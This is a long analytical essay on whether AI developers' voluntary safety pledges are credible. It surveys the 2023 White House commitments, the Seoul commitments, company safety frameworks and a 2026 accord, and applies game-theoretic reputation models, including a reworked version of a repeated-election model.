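# Getting credible safety commitments from AI developers: how regulators and customers can press for promises, and what reputation can sustain

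## What a safety commitment is, and who can hold a developer to it

An AI safety commitment, or pledge, is a public statement by an AI developer that it will or will not do something for the sake of safety. A developer may promise to test a model before release, to guard it against theft, or to hold it back if the tests go badly. Since 2023 the largest developers have made many such promises, some on their own and some jointly at the request of governments. Most have no legal force. Their value depends on whether the developer keeps them when doing so becomes burdensome, and therefore on what it would lose by breaking them.

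### The promise and the delay

Suppose a developer announces in January that it will release no model until outside testers have cleared it. The announcement reassures cautious customers, who sign contracts worth $10 million in profit (all figures here are illustrative). In June the testers examine the next model. There is a one-in-three chance that they find a serious fault, and repairing it would delay the launch at a cost of $15 million. In January the promise is worth making, because it brings in $10 million against an expected cost of $5 million. If the testers do find a fault in June, the developer has the $10 million whatever it decides. Keeping the promise would then cost it $15 million, and breaking the promise would cost it nothing unless customers, regulators or someone else makes the developer bear a cost.

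Economists call this problem time inconsistency, which means that a plan that is best when it is made is no longer best when it has to be carried out. The problem can arise even if the developer meant its promise in January. Customers who foresee that the developer would back out in June will not pay the $10 million for that promise. The developer then earns nothing from the promise, though it would have earned $5 million on average by making it and keeping it. Developers can therefore have a selfish reason to want someone to hold them to their promises. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has made a similar argument for SB 53, a California law on AI transparency that took effect in January 2026. In its view, the law ensures that safety practices "can't be abandoned quietly later" as models improve or competition grows.

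In August 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, described two worrying developments in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). One was an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models. The other was early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the level of hacking ability that the company's rules class as "Critical". Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused two weeks of deployment-focused reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) and kept its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI did delay some of its work for the sake of caution, but this is an imperfect test of whether a developer will keep a pledge. The incident gave OpenAI reasons to stop that had nothing to do with its earlier promises, and the company also planned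 to rewrite its safety rules. A rewrite can make rules stricter or looser, and it is one way out of a promise that has become hard to keep.

### Commitments, forecasts, goals and legal duties

A promise is credible if the people who hear it have reason to expect the developer to keep it, because keeping it will be in the developer's interest when the time comes. A sincere promise may not be credible. Some executives would keep a promise out of conviction even against the developer's interest, but outsiders cannot observe conviction, and executives leave. Cheap talk is a statement that requires no sacrifice to make and binds nobody by itself. The January announcement is cheap talk until some consequence is attached to it, even if every word of it is true. Reneging means breaking a promise after benefiting from having made it, as the developer would if it launched the faulty model in June.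 The audience is anyone who hears the promise and can reward or punish the developer.

Developers' documents also contain sentences that sound like commitments but aren't. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, has several kinds of statement within a few pages. "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months" is a commitment because it specifies who will do what and by when, so an outsider can check whether it was kept.

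The same policy requires a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of planned improvements in security and other safety work. Anthropic describes the entries as "not hard commitments but rather public goals", so a company that misses one has not broken a commitment. The miss may still damage its reputation. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary on the policy, notes Anthropic's own remark that falling short would "reflect poorly" on the company.

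A forecast is weaker still. Anthropic writes, "We expect to continuously meet the criteria" on the danger that its models might help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, and adds that it cannot give guarantees against attackers who keep adapting. If the forecast turns out wrong, the company has misjudged or had bad luck, but it has not broken its word. That is presumably one reason to write "expect".

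A legal duty binds a developer even when it becomes inconvenient, and the state can enforce it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is voluntary, but the company keeps a separate document that "will serve as our compliance framework for SB 53", the California law. OpenAI likewise has a governance framework for "specific regulatory obligations" next to its voluntary one. The California law turns some of a developer's own pledges into duties, because it requires a large developer to write a safety framework and then comply with it. It also bans materially false or misleading statements about that compliance, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains, and a developer that does not follow its framework faces monetary penalties. The same promise can therefore be backed by fines in a compliance framework but mainly by the company's reputation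 in a voluntary policy.

A sentence's grammar does not always show whether it is a commitment. In the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's voluntary rules for dangerous capabilities, the company writes that it does "not deploy models that reach a High capability threshold" until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. This is worded as a description of what OpenAI does, but most readers will take it as a promise, and by the definition above it is one. However, the word "sufficiently" leaves the company to judge its own compliance, which matters to anyone who wants to punish a breach.

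### The main pledges since 2023

The first large joint pledge came on 21 July 2023, when the Biden administration announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had accepted voluntary commitments. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists eight commitments. The companies agreed to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, and to share information about risks with each other, governments and researchers. They also agreed to protect unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) from theft and to help outsiders find and report vulnerabilities. The remaining commitments were to develop ways to mark AI-generated content, publish what their systems can and cannot do, study harms to society such as discrimination, and apply AI to problems like cancer and climate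 change. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) records that Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability joined later that year.

Some of these commitments are easier to catch a company breaking than others. A company that skips testing before release has clearly broken its commitment, but prioritising research on societal risks is hardly a promise, since almost any amount of research would satisfy it. The Associated Press' *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) reported on the day of the announcement that the terms did not name who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

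The governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea obtained more demanding commitments at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. All seven original White House signatories agreed to them, along with Cohere, G42, IBM, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. In the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. In its framework, the company must set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how it will keep risks below them, and say what it will do if a model reaches one. In the extreme case, the signatories commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all", which would require a far greater sacrifice than anything in the White House list.

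The pledge also has two weak points. Each company sets its own thresholds, with "input from trusted actors" such as its home government, and the signatories reserved the right to change their approaches if they publish their reasons. A developer that finds a threshold inconvenient can therefore move it publicly without violating the letter of the pledge. The pledge's wording cannot determine whether the developer's audience will accept the change as learning or treat it as reneging.

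The third body of pledges is companies' own safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023, before Seoul. By December 2025 twelve developers had such documents, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025): Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and helped invent this kind of policy. A framework typically names dangerous capabilities, such as substantial help with a biological weapon, commits the company to test for them, and requires stronger security and safeguards as a model approaches them. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve and for halting development in eight. Four more companies had joined the Seoul commitments by December 2025, though METR's undated index, *Frontier AI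 Safety Policies*, still lists six signatories without a framework.

The latest joint pledge is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #83* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it. Its four points are monitoring of what models can do, an internal team to verify the controls, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee all of this. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a newsletter article hostile to the large developers, complains that the accord uses "should" throughout, sets no deadlines, names no auditors and includes no consequences for a company that does nothing. If that description is right, the gap that the Associated Press saw in 2023 still existed three years later.

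### Who can punish, and with what

Because the pledges contain so little enforcement, the pressure to keep them has to come from a developer's audiences, each of which can withhold something different.

Regulators can refuse approval where the law requires it, withhold government contracts, or withdraw leniency, meaning the choice to leave an industry alone when they could regulate it. In the United States, leniency is the most visible of these powers. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, takes the 2026 Accord as a sign that the country will stick to self-regulation, whereas Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Washington is considering giving the agreement legal force. The two accounts are compatible, because a government that could impose a binding rule can reward good behaviour by holding off and respond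 to bad behaviour by imposing it.

Customers can punish a developer for breaking a safety commitment by no longer buying from it. Investors can withhold capital, which hurts a developer that needs outside money for its next training run. But neither group will necessarily use this power to promote safety, and some may quietly prefer the breach. Investors lose money when caution delays a product, and a customer may want the new model this month and see the danger of a biological attack as remote.

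Employees can withhold their labour, and skilled researchers are hard to replace. Employees also see things that outsiders do not. Anthropic's policy provides for at least 200 employees to receive each Risk Report unredacted and lets staff report suspected violations anonymously. Anthropic also says in the policy that it wants outside reviewers' judgments to carry weight with "the public as well as our employees", which fairly directly identifies both groups as its audience.

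The press and the public can only withhold goodwill, which matters little until its loss leads to lost sales, harder recruitment or votes for stricter laws. Some of the people behind the safety frameworks still relied on this pressure. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) recalls that one aim of the original idea, which he helped METR develop, was to make developers hurry to put protections in place. The prospect of embarrassment at falling short of a published standard was enough for that purpose, so the commitments did not need to be ironclad.

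A regulator or a large investor can decide alone to punish a developer, but customers are numerous and each one is small. Suppose the developer in the earlier example has 300 customers and expects $100,000 in future profit from each, or $30 million in total. Skipping the repair in June saves it $15 million. A customer that leaves in protest costs the developer only $100,000, and may have to give up the best tool on the market. Skipping the repair becomes unprofitable only if more than 150 customers leave. Each of them would have to conclude that the developer broke its promise and expect many others to conclude the same.

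This is why scattered customers need a public test of whether the developer kept its word, and one that they will all read the same way. A missed publication date can serve as such a test, but the phrase "sufficiently minimized" cannot, because customers' experts will disagree about whether the safeguards are sufficient, and each customer will suspect that the others are staying with the developer. Most current frameworks have this problem. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores the twelve developers' documents on a single scale, finds their commitments so vague that it is difficult to determine whether a company has kept them. A company that combined the best practices of all its peers would score 54 per cent, three times the current median. A shared scale helps customers compare what developers have written down, but they could not use it to learn in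 June whether the testers had found a fault, so it provides at most half of what they need.

### When keeping a promise pays

Whether a developer keeps a costly promise then turns on three quantities. One is the gain from breaking it, G, which in the example is the $15 million that an early launch saves. Another is the value of the name at stake, V: what the developer expects to earn in future with a clean record beyond what it would earn after a known breach. If all 300 customers would leave, V is $30 million. The last is the chance of being caught, p. In the simplest case, where an undetected breach costs nothing and a detected one costs the whole of V, a developer that cares only about profit keeps its word if

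G ≤ p × V.

If breaking the promise gains the developer $15 million (G) and its reputation is worth $30 million (V), it will keep the promise only if it expects at least an even chance of discovery. If customers disagree about what counts as a breach and only half of them would leave, V falls to $15 million, and the promise holds only if discovery is certain. If a rival's launch raises the cost of delay from $15 million to $35 million, the gain from breaking the promise exceeds even the full $30 million, and no amount of monitoring will give the developer a financial reason to wait.

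## Reputation as security for a promise: the repeated-election model

In the example, the developer's good name was worth a fixed $30 million. In practice, its value depends on what people believe, because a reputation for keeping promises earns money only if the audience acts on those promises. The audience acts only on promises it expects the developer to keep, and the developer keeps only those that cost less than its reputation is worth. The value of the reputation and the size of the promise it can support must therefore be calculated together.

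*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) describes reputation as a valuable asset that its owner can put up as collateral. The comparison is useful but limited, because a reputation is worth something only while other people trust its owner, whereas a bank can estimate what a house would sell for regardless of what it thinks of the borrower.

In *Political Reputations and Campaign Promises* (2006; published in the *Journal of the European Economic Association* in 2007), the economists Aragonès, Palfrey and Postlewaite worked out which campaign promises voters have reason to believe when nothing forces the winner to keep them. The paper is not about AI, but its candidates face a simplified version of the developer's problem.

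### Two candidates and a line

Two candidates, L and R, compete in repeated elections with no known last election. A policy is a point on a line from −1 to 1. The median voter, who has half of the electorate on each side, wants policy 0. The candidate she expects to govern closer to 0 wins the majority.

Each candidate has an ideal point, the policy he would choose if he were free to. L's lies between −1 and 0, and R's between 0 and 1. Before every election, both points are redrawn at random, with every position in each range equally likely, and everyone sees the result. Aragonès and colleagues interpret the new draws as a change of issue. One campaign is about tax reform and the next about abortion, and a candidate may be close to the voters on one and far from them on the other.

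The candidates care only about policy, not about holding office. A candidate loses one unit of payoff for every unit of distance between his ideal point and the resulting policy. If R's ideal point is 0.5, he loses 0.2 when the policy is 0.3, and 1.2 when L wins and the policy is −0.7.

In each election, both candidates first promise a policy or decline to. The voters then choose, and the winner may pick any policy on the line, whatever he promised. If there were only one election, promises would be useless, because the winner would choose his ideal point and voters who foresaw this would ignore the campaign.

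When elections repeat, voters can decide whether to believe a candidate based on his past conduct. Aragonès and colleagues study an equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies in which nobody gains by changing only their own. In this equilibrium, voters believe a candidate who has never broken a promise, as long as what he promises isn't too far from his ideal point. Once he breaks a promise, they never believe him again and always expect him to govern at his ideal point.

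Voters punish a candidate who breaks a promise by no longer believing his promises, but they still elect him whenever his ideal point is better for the median voter than anything his rival can credibly offer. A threat to vote against him regardless of the alternative would not be credible, because carrying it out would sometimes mean choosing the worse policy. Disbelieving him requires no such sacrifice. Voters are also right to disbelieve him, because a candidate whom nobody believes gains nothing by keeping his word and so governs at his ideal point.

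The last part of the model is the discount factor δ, which is how much the candidate values the next election's payoff relative to today's. Aragonès and colleagues define it as δ = λβ, where β is ordinary patience and λ is the probability that the candidate will run in any future election. A patient politician who is about to retire therefore has a low δ.

### How large a promise voters can believe

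A candidate can credibly promise to move at most a distance d from his ideal point. If he wins after promising to move the full distance but then governs at his ideal point, he gains d. Breaking a smaller promise gains him less, so d is the most he can gain by reneging.

He loses the use of his good name in later elections. We can measure that loss by comparing L with and without a good name, against a rival who has already lost his own. Let a be the distance of L's ideal point from 0, and b the distance of R's.

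If a is smaller than b, L wins at his own ideal point and needs no promise. If a exceeds b by more than d, he cannot credibly promise enough to win, even with a good reputation. His reputation matters only when he is further from the voters than R, but by no more than d. With a good reputation, he then wins by promising −b, which the median voter likes exactly as much as R's policy. (Aragonès and colleagues assume he wins the tie, since he could have promised slightly more.) Keeping the promise leaves him a − b worse off than his ideal policy would. Without a good reputation, he would have lost the election and been a + b worse off under R's policy, so his reputation gains him the difference, 2b.

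Averaging this saving over all possible draws gives the value of a good name in one election:

∫₀^(1−d) 2b·d db + ∫_(1−d)^1 2b(1 − b) db = (1 − (1 − d)³)/3.

The first integral covers the draws in which there is room for the full distance d, and the second those in which the end of the line cuts it short. Future elections count δ, δ², δ³ and so on, which add up to δ/(1 − δ). The total cost of reneging is therefore

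δ/(1 − δ) × (1 − (1 − d)³)/3.

The cost is the same if the rival has a clean record, because payoffs fall in a straight line with distance.

The largest credible promise is the d at which gain and cost are equal. Setting them equal and dividing by d leaves a quadratic equation,

1 = δ/(1 − δ) × (1 − d + d²/3),

with the solution

d = (3/2) × (1 − √((4 − 5δ)/(3δ))).

The formula holds for δ between 1/2 and 3/4. Below 1/2, no promise is credible, and above 3/4, every promise up to the median voter's favourite policy is credible. With δ = 0.6, future elections together count 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as much as the current one, a good reputation is worth about 0.25 per election, and the largest credible promise is 0.38. With δ = 0.7, the largest credible promise is 0.77.

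| δ | Largest credible promise | Average distance of policy from the median voter | Chance that a disgraced candidate beats a clean one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.33 | 50% |
| 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 32% |
| 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 19% |
| 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.05 | 3% |
| 0.75 | 1 | 0 | 0% |

The third column applies the paper's formula for the median voter's welfare when both candidates have clean records. The fourth follows from how the ideal points are randomly drawn.

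The largest credible promise is very sensitive to δ. It halves when δ falls from 0.6 to 0.55, and it reaches zero at 0.5. The drop is steep because of the circularity mentioned at the start. When the future matters less, voters believe less, which makes a reputation worth less, so voters have to lower their belief again.

Credible promises benefit the median voter but, on average, not the candidates. Each candidate's expected payoff is −1/2 per election whether both have good reputations or neither does. A good reputation helps a candidate when his position is further from the voters' than his rival's, but his rival's good reputation forces him to make concessions when his own position is closer. He still has a strong reason to protect his reputation, because he would be much worse off if he lost it while his rival kept his.

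### All of a promise or none of it

Suppose δ is 0.6, L's ideal point is −0.7 and R's is 0.5. The most moderate policy L can credibly promise is −0.32. R matches it by promising 0.32 and wins. He then keeps his promise, because reverting to 0.5 would gain him 0.18 but lose him a reputation worth 0.38.

If L tries to do better by promising −0.2, voters will expect him to govern at −0.7, rather than at something like −0.32, the best promise he could be trusted to keep. Once in office, he would gain 0.5 by reneging and lose a reputation worth only 0.38, so he would renege. He would then go all the way to −0.7, because breaking the promise by any amount would destroy his reputation. By promising too much, L loses the credibility that a smaller promise would have had. Aragonès and colleagues give the example of Bob Dole, whose promise to cut taxes met with scepticism after he had argued against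 the idea for years.

A promise in this model is still cheap talk, and it matters only because of how voters react to it. The same policies could result without any promises if voters expected a particular policy from each winner and stopped trusting anyone who departed from it. But it is hard to see how so many voters would all come to expect the same policy. A public promise gives them a common standard, as it did for the 300 customers in the earlier example.

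There is always another equilibrium in which promises have no effect. Candidates say whatever they like, voters pay no attention, and winners govern at their ideal points. Voters are right to ignore promises because no candidate keeps them, and a candidate who kept one would get no credit. Between this equilibrium and the one above are many others in which voters believe only some of the credible promises. The formula for d therefore gives an upper limit on what voters will believe. At δ = 0.7, they could believe a promise of 0.77, but they may believe much less, or nothing.

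This makes evidence about real pledges harder to interpret. If AI developers made and kept only trivial pledges, it might be because their reputations were worth little to them. It might equally be because audiences had come to treat safety pledges as publicity, in which case the same companies could make and keep much larger pledges if people began to take them seriously. The two explanations call for different remedies, and it will be hard to tell from the record of kept and broken pledges which one is right.

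### What raises and lowers the limit

In the basic model nobody breaks a promise, because candidates promise only what they will want to keep. Aragonès and colleagues also consider a shock that moves the winner's ideal point after the election but before the decision. Some winners then break promises they made in good faith, because keeping them would now require too great a sacrifice. Voters may still have been right to believe those promises. The possibility of a shock also shrinks the largest credible promise, because a candidate who may lose his reputation anyway, through bad luck, has less reason to make sacrifices for it.

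Even fluctuations that everyone can see coming make promises harder to sustain. Cabral (2005), in *The Economics of Trust and Reputation*, shows this for a borrower who can either repay a loan of $1 or run off with it. Suppose the loan is interest-free and the borrower's project earns 50 cents in every period. The borrower then repays as long as δ is at least 0.5. If the project instead earns 80 cents in good periods and 20 cents in bad ones, with equal probability, its average earnings are the same, but δ must be at least 0.62 for the borrower to repay even in bad periods, when repaying earns the least. Similarly, a company that would honour its pledges in an average quarter may still break them in a quarter when a rival launches first.

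Stronger convictions, by contrast, make promises easier to sustain. Aragonès and colleagues repeat their analysis for candidates who suffer disproportionately from distant policies, so that, for example, twice the distance hurts four times as much. A small concession then hardly hurts a candidate, while a distant opponent's victory hurts him more than before. Some promises are credible at any δ above zero, and a candidate facing a rival whom nobody trusts can credibly promise the median voter's preferred policy once δ reaches 2/3, instead of 3/4. The researchers argue informally that polarisation has a similar effect. A candidate's reputation helps him keep the other side out of office, so it is worth more to him the further away the other side is.

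When more candidates compete, each has a smaller chance of winning a future election, so each benefits less from a good reputation and can credibly promise less. Aragonès and colleagues credit this observation to the economist Abhijit Banerjee and do not prove it formally. By the same logic, young politicians should be more trustworthy than old ones, unless their youth also makes them less likely to win.

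The paper also reverses the model, fixing the candidates' ideal points at opposite ends of a line from 0 to 1 and letting the median voter's wishes change from one election to the next. This version may be closer to the case of companies with settled aims and a fickle public. No promise is then credible unless δ exceeds 2/3, and at δ = 0.7 the limit is 0.29, compared with 0.77 in the original model. The new assumptions change the numbers but not the direction of the result. The limit also falls if voters forgive after a time, and it can fall if they consider the future when they bargain.

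### From candidates to developers

In the AI version of this model, each election becomes a round of competition, such as the time between one major AI model and the next. A policy becomes the amount of caution a developer exercises with that AI model: how long it tests, how heavily it guards the weights, and whether it releases the model at all. The developer's ideal point is the caution it would choose if no outsider could reward or punish it. This is unlikely to be zero, since a developer has its own reasons to avoid a disaster. It also changes from one AI model to the next, as candidates' ideal points change between elections. Four extra weeks of testing may set a developer back only a little when the market is quiet, but a great deal when two rivals are about to launch. The distance d is then the caution a developer promises beyond what it would have chosen anyway, measured by how much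 the developer loses by exercising it.

By this measure, some pledges that sound alike differ greatly in size. Under the Seoul promise, a company would give up a model whose risks are intolerable. If abandoning a finished model would cost the company more than its reputation is worth, the audience should give the promise no credit and expect the company to do whatever it would have done without one. But a company that believed its model might cause a catastrophe would probably want to hold it back for its own sake, so keeping the promise would then take less sacrifice than the wording suggests. The hard cases arise when outsiders see a severe risk and the company's staff do not.

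The median voter corresponds to whoever decides the outcome of a round. Where a government licenses or buys models, that may be one agency, and the analogy is fairly close. It fits customers less well because they buy separately, and a developer that loses the cautious half can still do well by selling to the other half. Winning is therefore a matter of degree and consists of gaining contracts, capital, recruits and lenient regulation.

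Developers want these things for their own sake, whereas the model's candidates get nothing from office itself. This difference matters because AI developers probably all stand on the same side of the median voter, each preferring somewhat less caution than the public would like, while L and R stand on opposite sides. Aragonès and colleagues point out that a purely ideological candidate has no use for promises if his rival is on the same side but closer to the voters. To win, he would have to promise a policy even further from his ideal point than the rival's, and he would rather let the rival govern. A developer in that position does have a use for promises, because it wants the contract. Its good name is worth the business it brings in, so the expression (1 − (1 − d)³)/3, which measures the benefit of keeping an opponent out of office, does not apply. The figure of 0.38 is not a prediction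 about any company. The earlier comparison between the gain from breaking a promise and the value of the name still applies, but it now depends on δ.

The discount factor δ carries over almost unchanged. For a developer, its component λ is the chance that there will be another round in which the developer's reputation matters. The developer might go bankrupt before then, or a rival might pull so far ahead that nobody compares promises any more. Suppose that a developer gives the next round a weight of 0.9 for patience alone. If it puts the chance of another round at 80 per cent, δ is 0.72, and the largest credible promise in the election model would be 0.85. If it lowers that estimate to 60 per cent, δ falls to 0.54 and the promise to 0.16. At 55 per cent, no promise is credible. The largest credible promise can therefore shrink just because the developer expects the competition to end sooner,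 even if it has become no greedier. However, model releases follow one another much faster than elections, which makes each future round weigh more.

The results on conviction are harder to apply to AI developers. By the logic of the election model, a developer whose leaders think a rival would handle the technology recklessly has more to lose from damaging its reputation, so it can credibly promise more. But the same belief gives it a reason to break a promise to pause, since pausing lets the rival get ahead. This second effect cannot arise in the election model, because the winner governs alone until the next vote.

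That points to what I take to be the largest gap in the analogy.

Voters who choose the candidate with the more moderate promise get the more moderate policy, because the losing candidate doesn't govern. But a developer that loses a contract still trains and releases its model. A hospital that buys only from the most careful developer protects itself against a faulty product, but it is as exposed as before to an epidemic that somebody starts with the help of a careless developer's model.

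### When the audience does not know whom it is dealing with

Voters in the election model know exactly what each candidate wants, so they can tell which promises he will keep. Outsiders do not know how much a month's delay would hurt an AI developer, or how much its leaders care about safety for its own sake. They will therefore believe some promises they should not, and dismiss others that the developer would have kept. They may also fail to notice when a developer breaks a promise.

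A separate family of models starts from this ignorance. Cabral writes that in models of repetition people expect someone "to do something", while in this other family they believe someone "to be something". Mailath and Samuelson (2013), in *Reputations in Repeated Games*, observe that in models of repetition "reputation" is only a name for one equilibrium among several. A long record of good conduct in those models gives nobody a further reason to expect more of it, so in the election model a candidate who has kept twenty promises is no more credible than a newcomer who has broken none.

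If the audience is unsure of the promiser's type, the promiser's record is evidence of it. Mailath and Samuelson use a firm that can make a high or a low effort for a succession of customers, who will order a customised product only if they expect high effort. When customers know that the firm cares only about profit, there is an equilibrium in which it never makes a high effort and they never expect one. But if customers think it just possible that the firm is a kind that always makes a high effort, a patient firm can escape this equilibrium by making a high effort round after round. Each time customers expect low effort and see high effort, they raise their estimate that the firm is the reliable kind, until they come to expect high effort. So a little doubt about whether a developer cares only about profit can help it. If a few people think at the outset that it might mean its pledges,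 it can win over the rest by keeping expensive ones, at a loss to begin with.

*Trust and betrayals* (Pei 2021) studies a patient player who always gains something by betraying those who trust him, and who alone knows how much. Even in his best equilibrium, he earns less than he would if he could bind himself in advance. An AI developer is probably more like this player than like a firm that might be incapable of cheating.

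The two families differ most sharply over what happens when the last round is known in advance. The election model works only if it isn't. In a known last round, no promise would be credible, because there would be nothing left to lose by breaking it. Conduct in the second-to-last round would then have no effect on the last, so promises would fail there too, and so on back to the first round.

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, show how a small doubt stops this unravelling. In their model, a monopolist faces a series of firms that may enter its markets one by one. Fighting an entrant costs the monopolist money, but it still wants to be known for fighting. If the potential entrants are certain that it dislikes fighting, they all enter. Suppose instead that they see a one in ten chance that it enjoys fighting, and that an entrant gains half a unit if the monopolist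 gives way and loses half a unit if it fights. Then the first 97 of 100 potential entrants stay away. The monopolist is first tested when three markets remain, and from then on it may give in. If it gives in even once, the remaining firms conclude for good that it is weak. Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, reach much the same result by assuming that entrants suspect the firm may be following a fixed rule of behaviour. They also find that a firm will spend more on a reputation the longer it expects to use it.

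If AI developers believe that their race will end, perhaps with a system so capable that whoever builds it no longer needs anyone's goodwill, their pledges need not collapse today. A developer could keep its word for years, then abandon its pledges in the last few rounds, when the models would be most dangerous. Its clean record until then would be poor evidence of what it would do next, because a developer that meant its pledges and one that was waiting for the end would have behaved the same way.

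Voters in the election model can also recover from a mistake. If a winner betrays them, they live with his ideal policy for one term and know not to trust him next time. A single breach by an AI developer may be irreversible. If a released model makes an attack possible, disbelieving the developer in later rounds does not help the victims, and it punishes the developer only if later rounds take place. Shocks make some developers break promises they made sincerely, so an audience that relies on reputation alone has to accept an occasional breach. That is tolerable when the pledge is to publish a report every few months, but not when it is to hold back a model that could help cause mass deaths. In that case, the audience needs some way to stop the release beforehand.

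## What happens when a forward-looking audience asks for more

Voters in the election model take the better of two credible offers, so a candidate who starts out closer to them only has to match his rival. In the earlier example with δ = 0.6, the best L could credibly promise was a policy 0.32 away from the median voter's, and R won by promising the same. R could credibly have promised a policy only 0.12 away, since his ideal point was 0.5 away and he could credibly move up to 0.38 from it. The policy he promised was therefore 0.2 closer to his own ideal than the best he could have offered voters.

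A forward-looking audience, one that sets its demands today to shape later behaviour, might not let him keep it. Aragonès and colleagues consider this in one paragraph near the end of their paper. They observe that voters who care about the future but keep choosing the better offer don't change the outcome. Voters who threaten to stop believing R unless he promises 0.12 do change it, and may come to regret it. People who press AI developers for pledges can likewise settle for a pledge as good as the best a competitor can offer, or insist on the most that the developer could be trusted to deliver.

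### Why a larger demand can shrink the promise

The argument runs as follows.

1. The candidate closer to the voters wins by matching his rival's best credible promise, and he could often credibly promise more.
2. If voters will treat him as untrustworthy unless he promises and delivers everything he credibly can, he will comply as long as this costs him less than his reputation is worth.
3. He expects voters to make the same demand in later elections, and each extra concession comes out of what he would have gained from a good reputation. His reputation is therefore worth less to him.
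4. A candidate keeps a promise only if breaking it would gain him less than his reputation is worth, so the largest credible promise shrinks.
5. The same limit applies to his rival, who can now offer less too.

Voters therefore gain in lopsided elections, where the winner previously conceded little or nothing, and lose in close ones, where competition already forced both candidates to promise nearly all they could. Aragonès and colleagues describe this trade-off but do not calculate whether the gains or the losses are larger.

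The demand also means that keeping a promise is no longer enough to earn a good reputation. If R promises 0.32 and governs at 0.32, these voters would treat him as if he had lied. Similarly, a developer that made a modest pledge and honoured it would be no better off than one that made a grand pledge and broke it. Some developers might conclude that modest pledges are not worth making.

### Kumar's attempt to work it out

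*Electoral Competition with Credible Promises and Strategic Voters* (Kumar, 2025) turns that paragraph into a model. Voters require any candidate with a clean record to move as far toward them as he credibly can if doing so would win him the election. If he refuses, they never believe him again. Kumar agrees that the largest credible promise shrinks, but claims that voters still benefit, with a "unanimous rise in their expected utility".

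The paper is a draft marked not for citation, and its formulas do not support the claim. The formula for the largest credible promise against a disgraced rival is 6(1 − 1/δ), which is negative for every δ between 0 and 1. The formula for a rival with a clean record is supposed to apply from δ = 3/5 upwards, but at 3/5 it requires the square root of a negative number. Another equation gives a good reputation a negative value, in which case nobody would protect one.

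One problem is that Kumar's candidates must move the full distance even when they start close to the median voter, so some go past her and end up further away than they began. He also requires L to make the extra concession in situations where R, in the mirror-image position, doesn't have to. The paper's idea is still worth pursuing, but with different arithmetic.

### The calculation done again

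The following calculation is new and appears in neither paper. It changes only one assumption of the original election model. A winning candidate with a clean record must now always move the full distance d toward the median voter, stopping if he reaches her position. If he does less, voters never believe him again.

As before, let a be the distance of L's ideal point from the median voter, and b the distance of R's. Suppose L has a clean record and R does not, so everyone expects R to govern at his ideal point. How L's reputation affects him depends on the draw.

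If a is smaller than b, L would have won without a reputation and governed as he pleased. With a reputation, he has to give up the smaller of a and d. His reputation therefore leaves him worse off in these elections, which it never did in the original model.

If a exceeds b by less than d, L would have lost without a reputation and suffered a + b under R's policy. With a reputation, he wins and gives up only the smaller of a and d. If a exceeds b by more than d, he loses with or without a reputation.

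Averaging over all draws, a good reputation is worth

d(1 − d)²/2

per election. The figure is the same if R also has a clean record and faces the same demand. The original model gave (1 − (1 − d)³)/3, which rises steadily with d. The new expression peaks at d = 1/3, where it is only 0.07, and then falls to zero at d = 1. A candidate who must always govern exactly as the median voter wishes gains nothing, on average, from being trusted to do so.

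Breaking the largest promise still gains a candidate d. Setting this equal to the value of his reputation over all future elections gives

d = δ/(1 − δ) × d(1 − d)²/2,

and dividing both sides by d and solving gives the largest credible promise:

d = 1 − √(2(1 − δ)/δ).

This holds for δ above 2/3. At 2/3 or below, no promise is credible, whereas ordinary voters could believe some promises when δ was above 1/2.

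At δ = 0.7, the largest credible promise falls from 0.77 to 0.07. To see why, suppose voters demanded the old limit of 0.77 from every clean winner. L's reputation would save him 0.19 per election in contests he would otherwise have lost, but leave him 0.16 worse off in contests he would have won anyway. The net gain of 0.02 (after rounding) is worth about 0.05 over all future elections. No candidate would give up 0.77 to protect 0.05, so voters would not believe a promise that large.

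They recover part of the loss, because every clean winner now moves the full distance, even if that distance is small. But the average policy ends up 0.26 from the median voter, compared with 0.05 when she let the winner match his rival. The table compares the two rules and a milder one discussed below.

| δ | Limit, winner need only match | Average distance from median voter | Limit, full move always demanded | Average distance | Average distance, full move demanded only while both are clean |
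|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.004 |
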